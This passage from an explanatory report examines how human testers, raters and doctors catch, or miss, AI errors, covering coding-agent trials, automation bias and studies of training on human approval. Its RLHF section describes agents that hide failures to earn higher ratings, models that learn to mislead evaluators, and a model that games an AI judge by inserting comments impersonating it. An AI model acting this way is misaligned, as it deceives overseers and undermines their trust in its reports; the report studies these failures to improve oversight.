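| Total members' charges | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

The catch rate ranged from 8% to 75% across the six errors, so a different six could have given an overall figure very different from 39%. Dissanayake and colleagues say their pilot didn't show this spread. An organisation that plants errors in its own test may find it equally hard to guess which ones will be difficult to catch.

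The problem with back-to-back classes may have been hard because it appears only when one class ends at the exact moment another begins. The refund problem may have been easier because people are familiar with refunds and know what one should do to a bill. If this guess is right, testers do best on errors that resemble something they already deal with.

The setting was artificial in other ways. The functions were short, the researchers chose the errors, and one participant admitted to checking less because the tasks felt low-stakes. Someone whose own customers were waiting for refunds might check more carefully, but real projects contain far more code than anyone could read in ten minutes.

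### Confidence after a missed error

Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks (79%) where they failed to fix the silent error. They were hardly more confident when they succeeded, averaging 4.30 after a fix and 4.12 after a failure in the first round. A manager would therefore have learned very little by asking them whether the work was ready.

Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, averaging 4.14 for errors they fixed and 3.49 for errors they missed. Sixteen people fixed one silent error and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough for the one they fixed. Finding an error may make a check feel more thorough, which would explain some of the gap. The ratings were also useful only for comparing one person's answers with each other, because participants who generally rated themselves highly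 did not check more than the rest.

Participants also spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent error, compared with 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself, so the difference doesn't prove that slower checking finds more errors.

An experiment without repairs helps to separate the two. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions, which are short statements a program uses to check its own results. The programmers accepted 74% of the sound assertions but recognised only 49% of the faulty ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both kinds, whether they were right or wrong.

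The programmers took 123 seconds on average when they spotted a faulty assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted one. With sound assertions, right and wrong answers took almost the same time. Slower checking therefore seems to go with finding errors, although some of the extra time probably went into confirming a suspicion. Ten other programmers, who thought aloud while doing similar tasks, mostly constructed counterexamples after something had already struck them as wrong.

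One function in the study returned the items that two lists had in common, without duplicates. The faulty assertion could require a duplicate if the first list contained a shared item twice. Only 10% of the people who saw this assertion recognised the fault, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it.

The participants also rejected 26% of the sound assertions, so an organisation would have to check whether each reported defect is real. If testers with the same error rates reviewed 100 outputs, ten of them faulty, they would flag about five of the faulty outputs and 23 of the sound ones.

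Written explanations, which many AI tools now supply with their output, brought no overall benefit in this experiment. Participants given incomplete explanations were less accurate than those given exact ones, and more confident than those given none (4.25 versus 3.99). Most of the material came from GPT-3.5, an old model. Kaufman and Murali expect the results to apply to newer models because they were studying human understanding, but newer models' errors may be easier or harder to recognise.

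Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, offers an explanation for such misplaced confidence that isn't specific to AI. People remember the errors they find and fix, but they can't sense how many are left. A tester who has caught two mistakes in a report may feel that they have checked it well, even if they missed a third.

Fluent writing probably makes errors even harder for users to notice. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate chatbot answers over three rounds. The evaluators often confused correctness with qualities such as relevance and consistency, and they relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser.

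### What feedback and visible failures changed

After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how well their solutions had done. Participants then fixed 51% of silent errors, up from 28%. They made extra checks in 92% of tasks before this feedback and 91% after it. They improved mostly by targeting those checks better and understanding the results. One participant, surprised to have failed a task, suspected a trap in the questions and looked more carefully from then on.

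The experiment had no group without feedback, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Even so, showing testers what they have missed halfway through a trial takes little effort and might help them considerably. After the feedback, their average confidence on the silent-error tasks barely fell, from 4.17 to 4.09.

A visible failure seems to have made people more vigilant, but only briefly. When a silent error came directly after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24. When the agent had completed one task correctly in between, they fixed one of 11. This finding is tentative, because those 11 tasks came from only six people and, overall, participants did no better on silent errors after a visible failure than on those before it. But it agrees with older research on complacency after repeated success, which also affects doctors who review AI advice. In a trial of a fairly good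 assistant, most failures will come after a run of correct answers.

### What expertise buys

In the experiment with the coding agent, Python beginners fixed 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The percentages are imprecise because only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part, each facing two silent errors, but the trend was statistically significant. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants who were less experienced in Python weren't correspondingly less confident.

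Kaufman and Murali found no effect of programming experience, Python expertise or use of AI tools on accuracy. This may be compatible with Dissanayake and colleagues' result. Two thirds of Kaufman and Murali's participants were professional developers and most had at least moderate Python skills, so there were fewer beginners to compare with the rest. They also only had to judge a given statement, while Dissanayake and colleagues' participants could write their own tests, which gives skilled programmers more chances to use their knowledge.

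*Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) describes a 1993 experiment in which qualified accountants caught slightly more spreadsheet errors than business students. Experienced spreadsheet users were faster than inexperienced ones but found no more errors. For an AI trial, this suggests choosing people who know the work thoroughly, even if they rarely use AI, over keen AI users who know the work less well. The advantage may be modest, as it was for the accountants.

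Experts also miss many errors in people's work. Panko reports an average detection rate of 60% across nine spreadsheet experiments with more than 1,000 participants. In one study of experienced spreadsheet developers, half of the 14 errors had detection rates below 40%, and nobody found all 14. Individual programmers inspecting a piece of code typically find 20% to 40% of its errors, so the 39% in the coding experiment is not unusual.

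Planted errors don't seem to explain these low rates. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) used mistakes that people had made by accident, and inspectors found 54 of the 97. Working in groups helps more than experience seems to. In one of Panko's experiments, individuals caught 63% of the errors in a spreadsheet and teams of three caught 83%.

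Human observers can still find things that automated tests miss. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) reports on an agent system with 4,286 automated tests, all of which passed during most of the incidents it describes. The best detector of silent failures was a person who looked at the product as a user would. The team began holding weekly half-hour sessions in which the observer judged four things, including response quality and the number of needless alerts, and wasn't allowed to write code. This is one team's experience, and the observer could return every week, whereas an acceptance tester may see each output only once. But it is a good reason to keep users involved after sign-off.

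Expertise also doesn't guarantee that people will act on what they notice. In *EduPanel* (2026), teaching experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They agreed less with the faulty assessments than with the correct ones, yet they rarely changed their own ratings of the videos. A participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes but decided that five was "probably good enough". That may have been true for recipes, but an organisation testing an agent on invoices would want testers to report a missing one.

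Expertise thus makes testers more likely to think of trying a refund and to know what the result should be, but it doesn't give them a reliable sense of what they have missed. An expert's report of a defect they can demonstrate is solid evidence, but their assurance that there are no others is much weaker evidence.

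## Whether training on human approval makes wrong answers more convincing

Training on human approval may favour the kinds of error that users miss. The flattering ChatGPT update showed that a model can become more agreeable when developers train it partly on thumbs ratings, and something similar could happen with mistakes. If the people who rate answers during training notice only some kinds of error, training penalises the model only for those and may reward it for making wrong answers look right. If an organisation then asks similar people to test the product, they will probably miss the same errors.

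Researchers call this kind of training reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Asking people to rate every answer would cost too much, so developers usually build a reward model, which learns to predict people's ratings and then scores answers during training.

### A rater who sees only the final screen

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses mathematically what happens when raters see only part of what an agent did. In its model, the rater estimates the value of the agent's work by averaging over everything that could have produced the visible result, giving more weight to likelier possibilities. Training then favours the agent whose work looks best to the rater, even if another agent's work is better.

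Suppose an agent moves a company's customer records to a new system, and one step fails in 20% of runs. A complete transfer is worth 10 points to the company. A failure the agent reports is worth 4, because staff can finish the job by hand. A failure the agent hides is worth 0, because nobody knows records are missing. The rater sees only the final screen, which reads "Transfer complete" after both a success and a hidden failure.

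If the rater thinks 10% of these screens hide a failure, each one earns 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 points, while a reported failure earns 4.

| | Agent that reports failures | Agent that hides failures |
|---|---|---|
| True value of a failed run | 4 | 0 |
| Rater's score for a failed run | 4 | 9 |
| Average true value of all runs | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| Rater's average score for all runs | 8.0 | 9.0 |

Training on these scores would favour the agent that hides failures, although its work is worth less. Suspicion would correct this only if the rater believed that more than 60% of the "Transfer complete" screens conceal a failure, because only then would such a screen earn less than 4 points. The true figure for the hiding agent is 20%, so a rater who guessed it exactly would still give a hidden failure 8 points. Showing the rater the failed step would solve the problem, because a hidden failure would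 then score 0.

Lang and colleagues call this behaviour deceptive inflation. The agent gets a higher rating by leading the rater to overestimate its work, whether or not it intends to deceive. They describe a second fault, overjustification, in which an agent gives up some real value to make its good work visible. For instance, a very suspicious rater might push an agent into producing long logs that the user doesn't want. Lang and colleagues proved that if none of the truly best agents gets the highest ratings, the top-rated agent must show at least one of these faults.

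The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same screen, that the developer has unlimited ratings, and that training finds the behaviour with the highest score. It therefore shows that raters can create an incentive to hide failures, but not how often real training leads to hiding. In small simulations of an agent installing software, the agent switched from hiding errors to a normal installation at the level of suspicion the theory predicted.

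AI judges have similar difficulty judging tasks from final screens. *OSReward* (2026) reports a test in which they saw only the last five screenshots of computer tasks, and 88% of their errors were false approvals. On tasks longer than 16 steps, their accuracy fell from 76% to 57%, and the share of failed tasks they approved rose from 20% to 37%.

### An experiment with human evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic test of whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to people. They used RLHF to train small models on two tasks and had people judge answers from before and after the training, without telling them which were which.

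In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had to decide which answer was right. They had three minutes, and the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, so few people could have read one in full. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct and could run it on their own examples. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct judgements.

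Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model imitated people's judgements of similar answers and arguments. The other learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
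|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The paper's abstract lists increases in the acceptance of wrong answers of 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming, but these are percentage points. Relative to the starting rates, acceptance rose by about 60% in both tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators caught fell from 59% to 35% in the first reading experiment and from 70% to 52% in programming. The models' accuracy barely improved, and in the second reading experiment it fell by 1.8 points.

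After the model was trained on human approval, evaluators accepted around two thirds of its wrong answers to the reading questions. Each question had only two options, so they would have accepted about half of the wrong answers if they had ignored the model's arguments and guessed at random.

Lack of effort doesn't explain the result, because evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Nine of the ten evaluators made more errors than before, although with so few people this was only just statistically significant. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than the additional training itself.

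After training, the reading model was better at making weak arguments seem convincing. It supported one wrong answer about open-access journals with a made-up quotation full of economic statistics, and an evaluator gave those statistics as a reason for agreeing. In other answers, it picked out parts of the passage that favoured the wrong option. Before training, the model had been easier to catch because it sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other.

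In the programming task, evaluators often looked first for common mistakes, such as reading past the end of a list, and the trained model made fewer of these. It also wrote more tangled programs, so evaluators relied on running them on examples. In one case, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, and its tidy layout made the error easy to find. The trained model's program passed 26.8% of those tests but passed every test the evaluators wrote.

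### Faults in the training set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the code may have caused much of this effect. They had planned to build on the experiment and became suspicious when their copy of the trained reading model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. They posted their findings in December 2025 and presented them at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

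The reward model for the reading task saw the question, the two answers and the argument but not the passage, so it could reward plausibility but could not check correctness. During training, the language model saw only the opening of each passage, cut to about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether the shortened text still contained enough information to answer the question, and in 86% to 88% of cases it did not. Under these conditions, a model can hardly learn to answer correctly, though it can learn to argue more persuasively.

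They then corrected one of the three experiments, the reading task with general preferences. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the language model reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to 50%.

It is less clear which correction made the difference. When Chandna and colleagues cut the passages again but kept their other changes, the model learned little, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the newer model or the new instructions must also have mattered. In their summary, they attribute the original pattern entirely to the missing text, which is more than this result supports.

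The rerun also did not repeat the part with human evaluators. The model was still wrong 28% of the time, and nobody measured how convincing those wrong answers were. The rerun undermines the finding that training failed to improve the model, but it doesn't directly test the rise in the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted, from 46.7% to 70.2%.

The programming result is more credible. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and capped the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable solutions. But the reward came from running each program, so it had some connection to correctness. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this experiment, and they would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of its result. The result still rests on ten evaluators and a reward that checked only two easy cases.

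Wen and colleagues replied that they had built the flaws into the reward on purpose, because real raters with limited time can't check every answer against a long source either. They also stressed that they had neither prompted the models to deceive people nor directly rewarded deception. The reply is partly convincing, since office users often accept a summary without opening the document. But a hurried rater can still look something up, while a reward model that isn't given the passage can't. The original paper also didn't mention that the text was missing.

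Chandna and colleagues agree that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions. But they doubt that the experiment shows much about how large the problem is when developers use paid raters, and they think the published figures are probably much too high.

### Newer experiments

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of missing text by showing the judge the whole question and the whole written solution, though the judge was an AI model rather than a person. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on hard mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever the judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, accepted its answer. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems on its own.

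The trained model's accuracy peaked at about 73% and then declined, while its rewards kept rising and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The model learned to use authoritative language and to insert comments that impersonated the judge. About 90% of its solutions contained these comments by 30% of the way through training. A person would probably notice a solution that contained its own favourable verdict, so this trick may not work on human raters. Still, the experiment shows that a model can learn to exploit a judge that has all the relevant text but can't reliably work out the answer.

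Adding a second player that criticised each solution kept the judge more reliable and raised peak accuracy to about 75%, compared with 77% from training on the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues had to limit the critic's word count because in early trials it won almost every time by exploiting the judge's preference for long text.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) examined the claims models make rather than whether judges accept them. Before RLHF, the AI made explicitly positive claims in 20.9% of cases where the truth was unknown and 11.8% of cases where the truth was negative. These unsupported claims became more common after RLHF. The increase is consistent with raters rewarding confidence, but it doesn't show whether people became worse at spotting false claims.

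Explanations can also mislead people without being trained on human approval. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) describes an experiment in which high-school graduates judged answers to science and mathematics problems that were mostly too hard for them to solve. They accepted about 53% of wrong answers shown without an explanation, 58% of those shown with an argument in favour, and 47% of those shown with arguments for and against. With only 25 people in each group, these differences could be due to chance.

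In theory, training on human approval can make wrong answers more convincing, and Kenton and colleagues have produced a very similar effect with an AI judge. It is unclear how strongly this affects current products. Wen and colleagues used human evaluators, but their models were small and old, and their set-up is disputed. The newer training experiments used better models but didn't measure whether people were more easily fooled.

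### The blind spots that raters and testers share

The programming experiment shows how raters' habits can shape what a model learns. Wen and colleagues first found that evaluators checking programs wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests each, with no complicated inputs. They therefore rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This reward predicted the evaluators' verdicts better than true correctness did. After training, the model's wrong programs could pass tests that evaluators had just written, because people tend to think of the same simple cases.

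Acceptance testers and training raters are likely to think of the same cases. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment with a coding agent, most of the missed errors never showed up because nobody ran an example that would expose them. If training raters also forget to try a refund, their ratings contain no penalty for mishandling one.

A model can become harder to test in this way without learning to persuade anyone. Suppose it makes 100 errors in every 1,000 answers. Fifty are obvious, and testers catch 90% of them. The other fifty are subtle, and testers catch 10%, so they find 50 errors in total. If training removes 40 of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones, 60 errors remain and testers find 14. The catch rate has fallen from 50% to 23%. The new model is better, but it appears to have improved more than it has, because reported errors have dropped by 72% and actual errors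 by 40%.

Adding more testers of the same kind helps catch errors that some of them overlook, but not errors that all of them overlook. Groups caught more spreadsheet errors than individuals in Panko's experiment, presumably because one person noticed what another had missed. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar problem with AI evaluators. Pooling several of them made the rewards steadier, but with long training the model still learned faulty patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators approved, and its accuracy on school mathematics fell.

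Raters and testers overlap only partly. A payroll clerk knows the company's overtime rules and a paid rater probably doesn't, so the clerk may catch an error that survived training. Developers can also avoid relying on approval where they can check answers automatically, as in much of mathematics and programming. Kenton and colleagues list open-ended research and summaries of long documents among the tasks that lack such a check. Both are common uses of an office assistant, so testers who compare a summary with its source may be doing a check that the training raters skipped.

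## Doctors reviewing AI advice and drafts

If expertise helps people catch an AI system's errors, doctors should be especially good at it, because they have years of training and a missed mistake can harm a patient. Researchers have studied for decades how clinicians respond to decision software, and several recent experiments planted errors in the advice to see how many of them clinicians would catch.

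### How automation bias works

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) divides the mistakes caused by automation bias into commission and omission errors. A commission error means acting on wrong advice. For example, a doctor who rightly suspects a blood clot in the lung changes the diagnosis to pneumonia because the software suggests it. An omission error means failing to act because the software gives no warning. If a prescribing system that usually warns of dangerous drug combinations shows no warning, the doctor may assume that the combination is safe.

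People also tend to monitor a machine less closely after a run of successes, which psychologists call complacency. Complacency may explain why programmers in the coding experiment missed more silent errors after the agent had got a task right.

Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants. Designers automate a task because they think people are unreliable, then ask people to watch for the machine's failures. People do this job badly and lose the skills it requires. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research from aviation, medicine and the military. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises their review as finding that complacency and automation bias both depend on how people divide limited attention, and that people are especially likely to skip checks when they have many other things to think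 about. Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions do not prevent it.

If an assistant is right more often than a doctor, the doctor will make fewer mistakes by always following it. But the doctor will also pass on every mistake the assistant makes, so a hospital can't count the doctor as a safeguard.

### Planted errors in diagnosis

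*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside conventional references. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors for three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

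Physicians given sound advice averaged 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice that included the planted errors averaged 73.3%. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group. If these averages cover all six cases, the effect on the three cases with bad advice was probably about twice the overall gap.

The trial attributes this gap to automation bias, but some of it may come from the lack of good advice. A physician who recognized a bad recommendation and ignored it still lacked the help the other group got, and might have scored lower for that reason alone. The trial had no comparison group without access to ChatGPT to measure this effect.

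Researchers can isolate the bias by recording a doctor's own answer first and then counting how often bad advice overturns a correct one. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimates. Bad advice overturned correct judgements at a rate of about 7%, in line with the 6% to 11% that an earlier review found in other medical fields. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth. Pathologists who were more experienced, or who had been more confident in their unaided estimates, relied less on the AI.

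Doctors may rarely be misled by an AI system even if they are poor at resisting its errors, because a system that is usually right gives them few errors to resist. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, give enough detail to show this. In their study, 46 doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, the doctors saw the choice made by an AI system called CORA, along with the passages from medical texts it cited in support, and could then change their answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

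In only 48 of the 736 decisions from those sessions, the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong. The doctor gave up the right answer in 17 of those 48. That is 2% of all decisions, but 35% of those in which bad advice could have caused this error. A hospital that relies on doctors to catch the AI's errors should look mainly at the 35%.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did much worse. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and placed each one in a standard category. They saw suggested categories that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

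| Radiologists' experience | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Losing good advice can hardly explain such a steep fall, unless inexperienced radiologists can barely read a mammogram unaided. Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of these mammograms right. The ten correct suggestions in a row may have made the radiologists less careful, but every radiologist saw them, so the experiment can't show how much they contributed.

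### Doubting the advice and accepting it anyway

Most organisations find it easier to ask users whether they trust a system than to test whether they catch its errors. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) did both in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*. They recruited 59 nurses and nine physicians through a paid online panel and showed each participant 21 short cases with an AI diagnosis and recommendation. Eleven of the recommendations were wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, rated how much they trusted it, and then learned whether they had been right.

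The doctors accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and rejected 16% of the correct ones. The true share of errors they caught may be slightly below 50%, because the researchers counted 50 missing responses as rejections. The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study recognised faulty assertions at almost the same rate, although the tasks had little in common.

After statistical adjustment, participants rated wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than correct ones on a seven-point scale that combined trust, transparency and willingness to act, but in many cases they still accepted the wrong advice. An acceptance test that records only average trust could therefore show that users are suitably wary of bad output even though they still approve half of it.

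The panel did not verify anyone's professional licence, and most participants were nurses, who don't usually make diagnoses on their own. Both could have lowered the catch rate. On the other hand, participants received a correction after every case and lost points for every wrong decision, which few clinicians get at work.

### Intensive care doctors who stopped unsafe doses

Doctors don't always defer to AI advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 intensive care doctors did a ward round in a simulation suite, with a mannequin as the patient, working monitors and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor examined six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and prescribed doses of fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure before seeing an AI recommendation, which the researchers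 had written. The recommendation was unsafe for two of the six patients.

The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if the system were about to carry them out automatically. They would have either stopped or asked a senior colleague about 92%. They would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. Not all of those were clearly false alarms, since there is no agreed best dose for a patient with sepsis, but a system that doctors overrule this often would lose part of its value.

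Several conditions favoured the doctors. They had committed to a dose before seeing the advice, they were under no time pressure, and the researchers asked them outright whether they would stop the machine. They also knew that nobody had yet tested the system on new patients.

Perhaps most important, the unsafe doses were extreme, which Festor and colleagues concede may have inflated the result. Eye-tracking data from 19 of the doctors is consistent with this. These doctors looked at the AI's screen more when the advice was unsafe, but they didn't look more at its explanations or go back to the patient's chart. They probably recognised the bad doses by comparing them with the ones they had just chosen, so they might have missed a dose that was wrong by a smaller margin.

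The dermatology doctors had also committed to an answer first, but their wrong advice was a plausible option in an exam question and came with a passage of medical text. No experiment has varied all these conditions separately, so their relative importance is uncertain. Still, the contrast suggests that users will look far more reliable in a test with glaring errors than in one with subtle errors.

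Two junior doctors who had decided to stop an unsafe recommendation changed their minds when the nurse argued for following it. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but a tester on a pilot team may face similar pressure from colleagues who want to adopt the system.

### Checking a draft

Doctors still have to make a decision when AI gives them advice, but they only have to approve a draft. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) examined 1,570 drafts of replies to patients from real use. Clinicians had used 132 of them and discarded the rest. An automated checker found 0.27 errors per used draft and 0.69 per discarded draft, so the clinicians screened out many faulty drafts, whatever their reasons for rejecting them.

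However, a few subtle errors were more common in the drafts that clinicians used. For instance, these drafts more often failed to refer a patient for urgent care or to say what to do if symptoms got worse. The differences were at most 1.1 percentage points, or one or two drafts out of 132, so they could easily be due to chance. Clinicians may also have corrected some drafts before sending them.

Review can remove most errors when the reviewer already knows what the text should say. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor who dictated "no chest pain" and reads "chest pain" has an obvious reason to correct it. Notes written by a language model may be harder to check, because the mistakes can be as fluent as the rest of the text. *For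 the record* also notes that omissions are particularly hard to find.

### Remedies and what they cost

Training and warnings are the easiest remedies to organise. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still did worse with bad advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat, but it didn't fully protect them. The marketing staff in Virk and Liu's study saw a warning on every task and also missed many flaws.

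**Forming their own view first** gives doctors something to compare the advice with. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) measured the downside of this approach in a randomised trial with 70 US physicians. One group consulted a customised version of GPT-4 from the start. The other first worked through each case with conventional resources, then gave GPT-4 the case and their answers and received a comparison of their views with GPT-4's.

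The physicians who began with the AI scored 85% on average and those who consulted it second scored 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, the AI-first group scored 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps. That group also took slightly less time per case, 631 seconds compared with 688. The AI-second group averaged 723 seconds after excluding six people who hadn't followed the instructions, so forming an independent view first added about a minute and a half per case.

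Everett and colleagues planted no errors, and the AI alone scored at least as well as either group. The trial therefore shows what a hospital loses by asking doctors to think first, but gives little evidence of how much this protects against AI errors. Chanda and colleagues' results suggest that the protection is partial, since their doctors had all recorded an answer and still abandoned 17 of the 48 correct ones.

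The AI's second opinion may also have been less independent than it looked. Everett and colleagues told the AI to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers, but the transcripts suggested that those answers influenced it anyway. An assistant that leans towards the doctor's view can end up repeating it instead of checking it. Doctors would avoid this by asking for the AI's analysis before pasting in their own answers.

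**Showing sources** had the most uneven results. When CORA was right and the doctor was wrong, doctors switched to the right answer in 76.9% of cases where they judged that at least one cited passage supported it, and in 34% where they judged that none did. When CORA was wrong and the doctor was right, doctors kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where no passage seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one seemed to.

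No passage could truly have supported a wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues think the doctors mistook text about the right disease or drug for evidence of the specific claim. The causation could also run the other way. The doctors rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so doctors already inclined to switch may have rated them generously. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random.

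Citations were still a useful signal on average. CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most raters saw support in at least one passage, and 65.8% of the time when they didn't. But a doctor who treats a relevant-looking passage as proof won't check for the wrong answers that come with one. Explanations may carry a similar risk. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which AI explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although the explanations contained significant errors.

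**Pointing to likely errors** is more promising for drafts. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that compares an AI summary with the patient's record. A second model scores each sentence in the record for importance and for whether the summary covers it. The tool highlights the sentences that seem both important and missing. Its designers set the thresholds using documents with known omissions, so that the average share of omissions left unhighlighted stays below a chosen limit, such as 15%.

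In a preliminary study of 75 clinician reviews, the share of omissions covered during review rose from 50.4% to 79.0% with the tool, and reviews took no longer. The share that clinicians detected themselves rose only to 60.3%, which is the better measure of how the tool changed their checking.

The tool's usefulness also depends on the document. It highlighted 26% of the sentences in radiology findings and 29% in transcripts of consultations, but 62% and 66% in two sets of long hospital records, where a doctor would still have to read most of the record. Highlighting also creates a new risk of omission errors, because a doctor who gets used to the tool may assume that nothing is missing where it has highlighted nothing.

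### The rule that a doctor reviews everything

Many organisations adopt AI on the condition that a professional reviews every output. *From authoring to editing*, a paper on how trainee doctors should use AI note-takers, points out that this safeguard depends on the reviewer being competent at reviewing and the review actually happening. It finds no evidence of either in the published studies of these tools, which have mostly measured documentation time and the burden on doctors. Ontario has approved such note-takers for its doctors.

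Thorough review can reduce the time that an AI drafting tool saves. *For the record* reports that clinicians in simulations took 4.5 minutes on average to edit a draft note. At that rate, a doctor who sees 25 patients a day would spend nearly two hours editing. If the case for buying the tool assumes much less editing time, the savings may depend on doctors skimming the drafts.

Catch rates from experiments may not carry over to hospitals either. Between 30% and 52% of the advice was wrong in the experiments with radiologists, intensive care doctors and the online panel, so participants were often reminded that the AI could fail. A doctor whose assistant errs once in 100 drafts might go for days without seeing a mistake, and research on complacency suggests that the doctor will then check less. Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the registration of the Pakistani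 trial, also lists fatigue during long shifts among the likely causes of uncritical acceptance. Real patients may make doctors more careful than written cases do, but these experiments can't show which influence is stronger.

A hospital can test whether its doctors catch errors by putting known errors into some of the drafts they review and counting how many of those drafts they approve, with a safeguard to stop them from reaching patients. Chanda and colleagues recommend reporting the cases in which the system is wrong separately from the rest. In their study, overall accuracy rose by almost 12 percentage points, but a hospital that looked only at that gain would have missed that doctors gave up a third of their correct answers when CORA contradicted them.

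## Agents that report work they have not done

A doctor who reviews an AI draft can check it against the patient's record. But when an agent skips or fakes a step in a longer job, the finished work may not show it, so a tester has to redo the work or examine how the agent did it.

### People and agents doing the same jobs

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, recorded people and AI agents doing the same 16 tasks, including matching invoices, checking attendance records and designing a web page. Three freelancers with relevant experience and four agents did each task, producing 48 human recordings and 64 agent recordings. The agents were ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of the open-source OpenHands, one running on GPT-4o and the other on Claude Sonnet 4.

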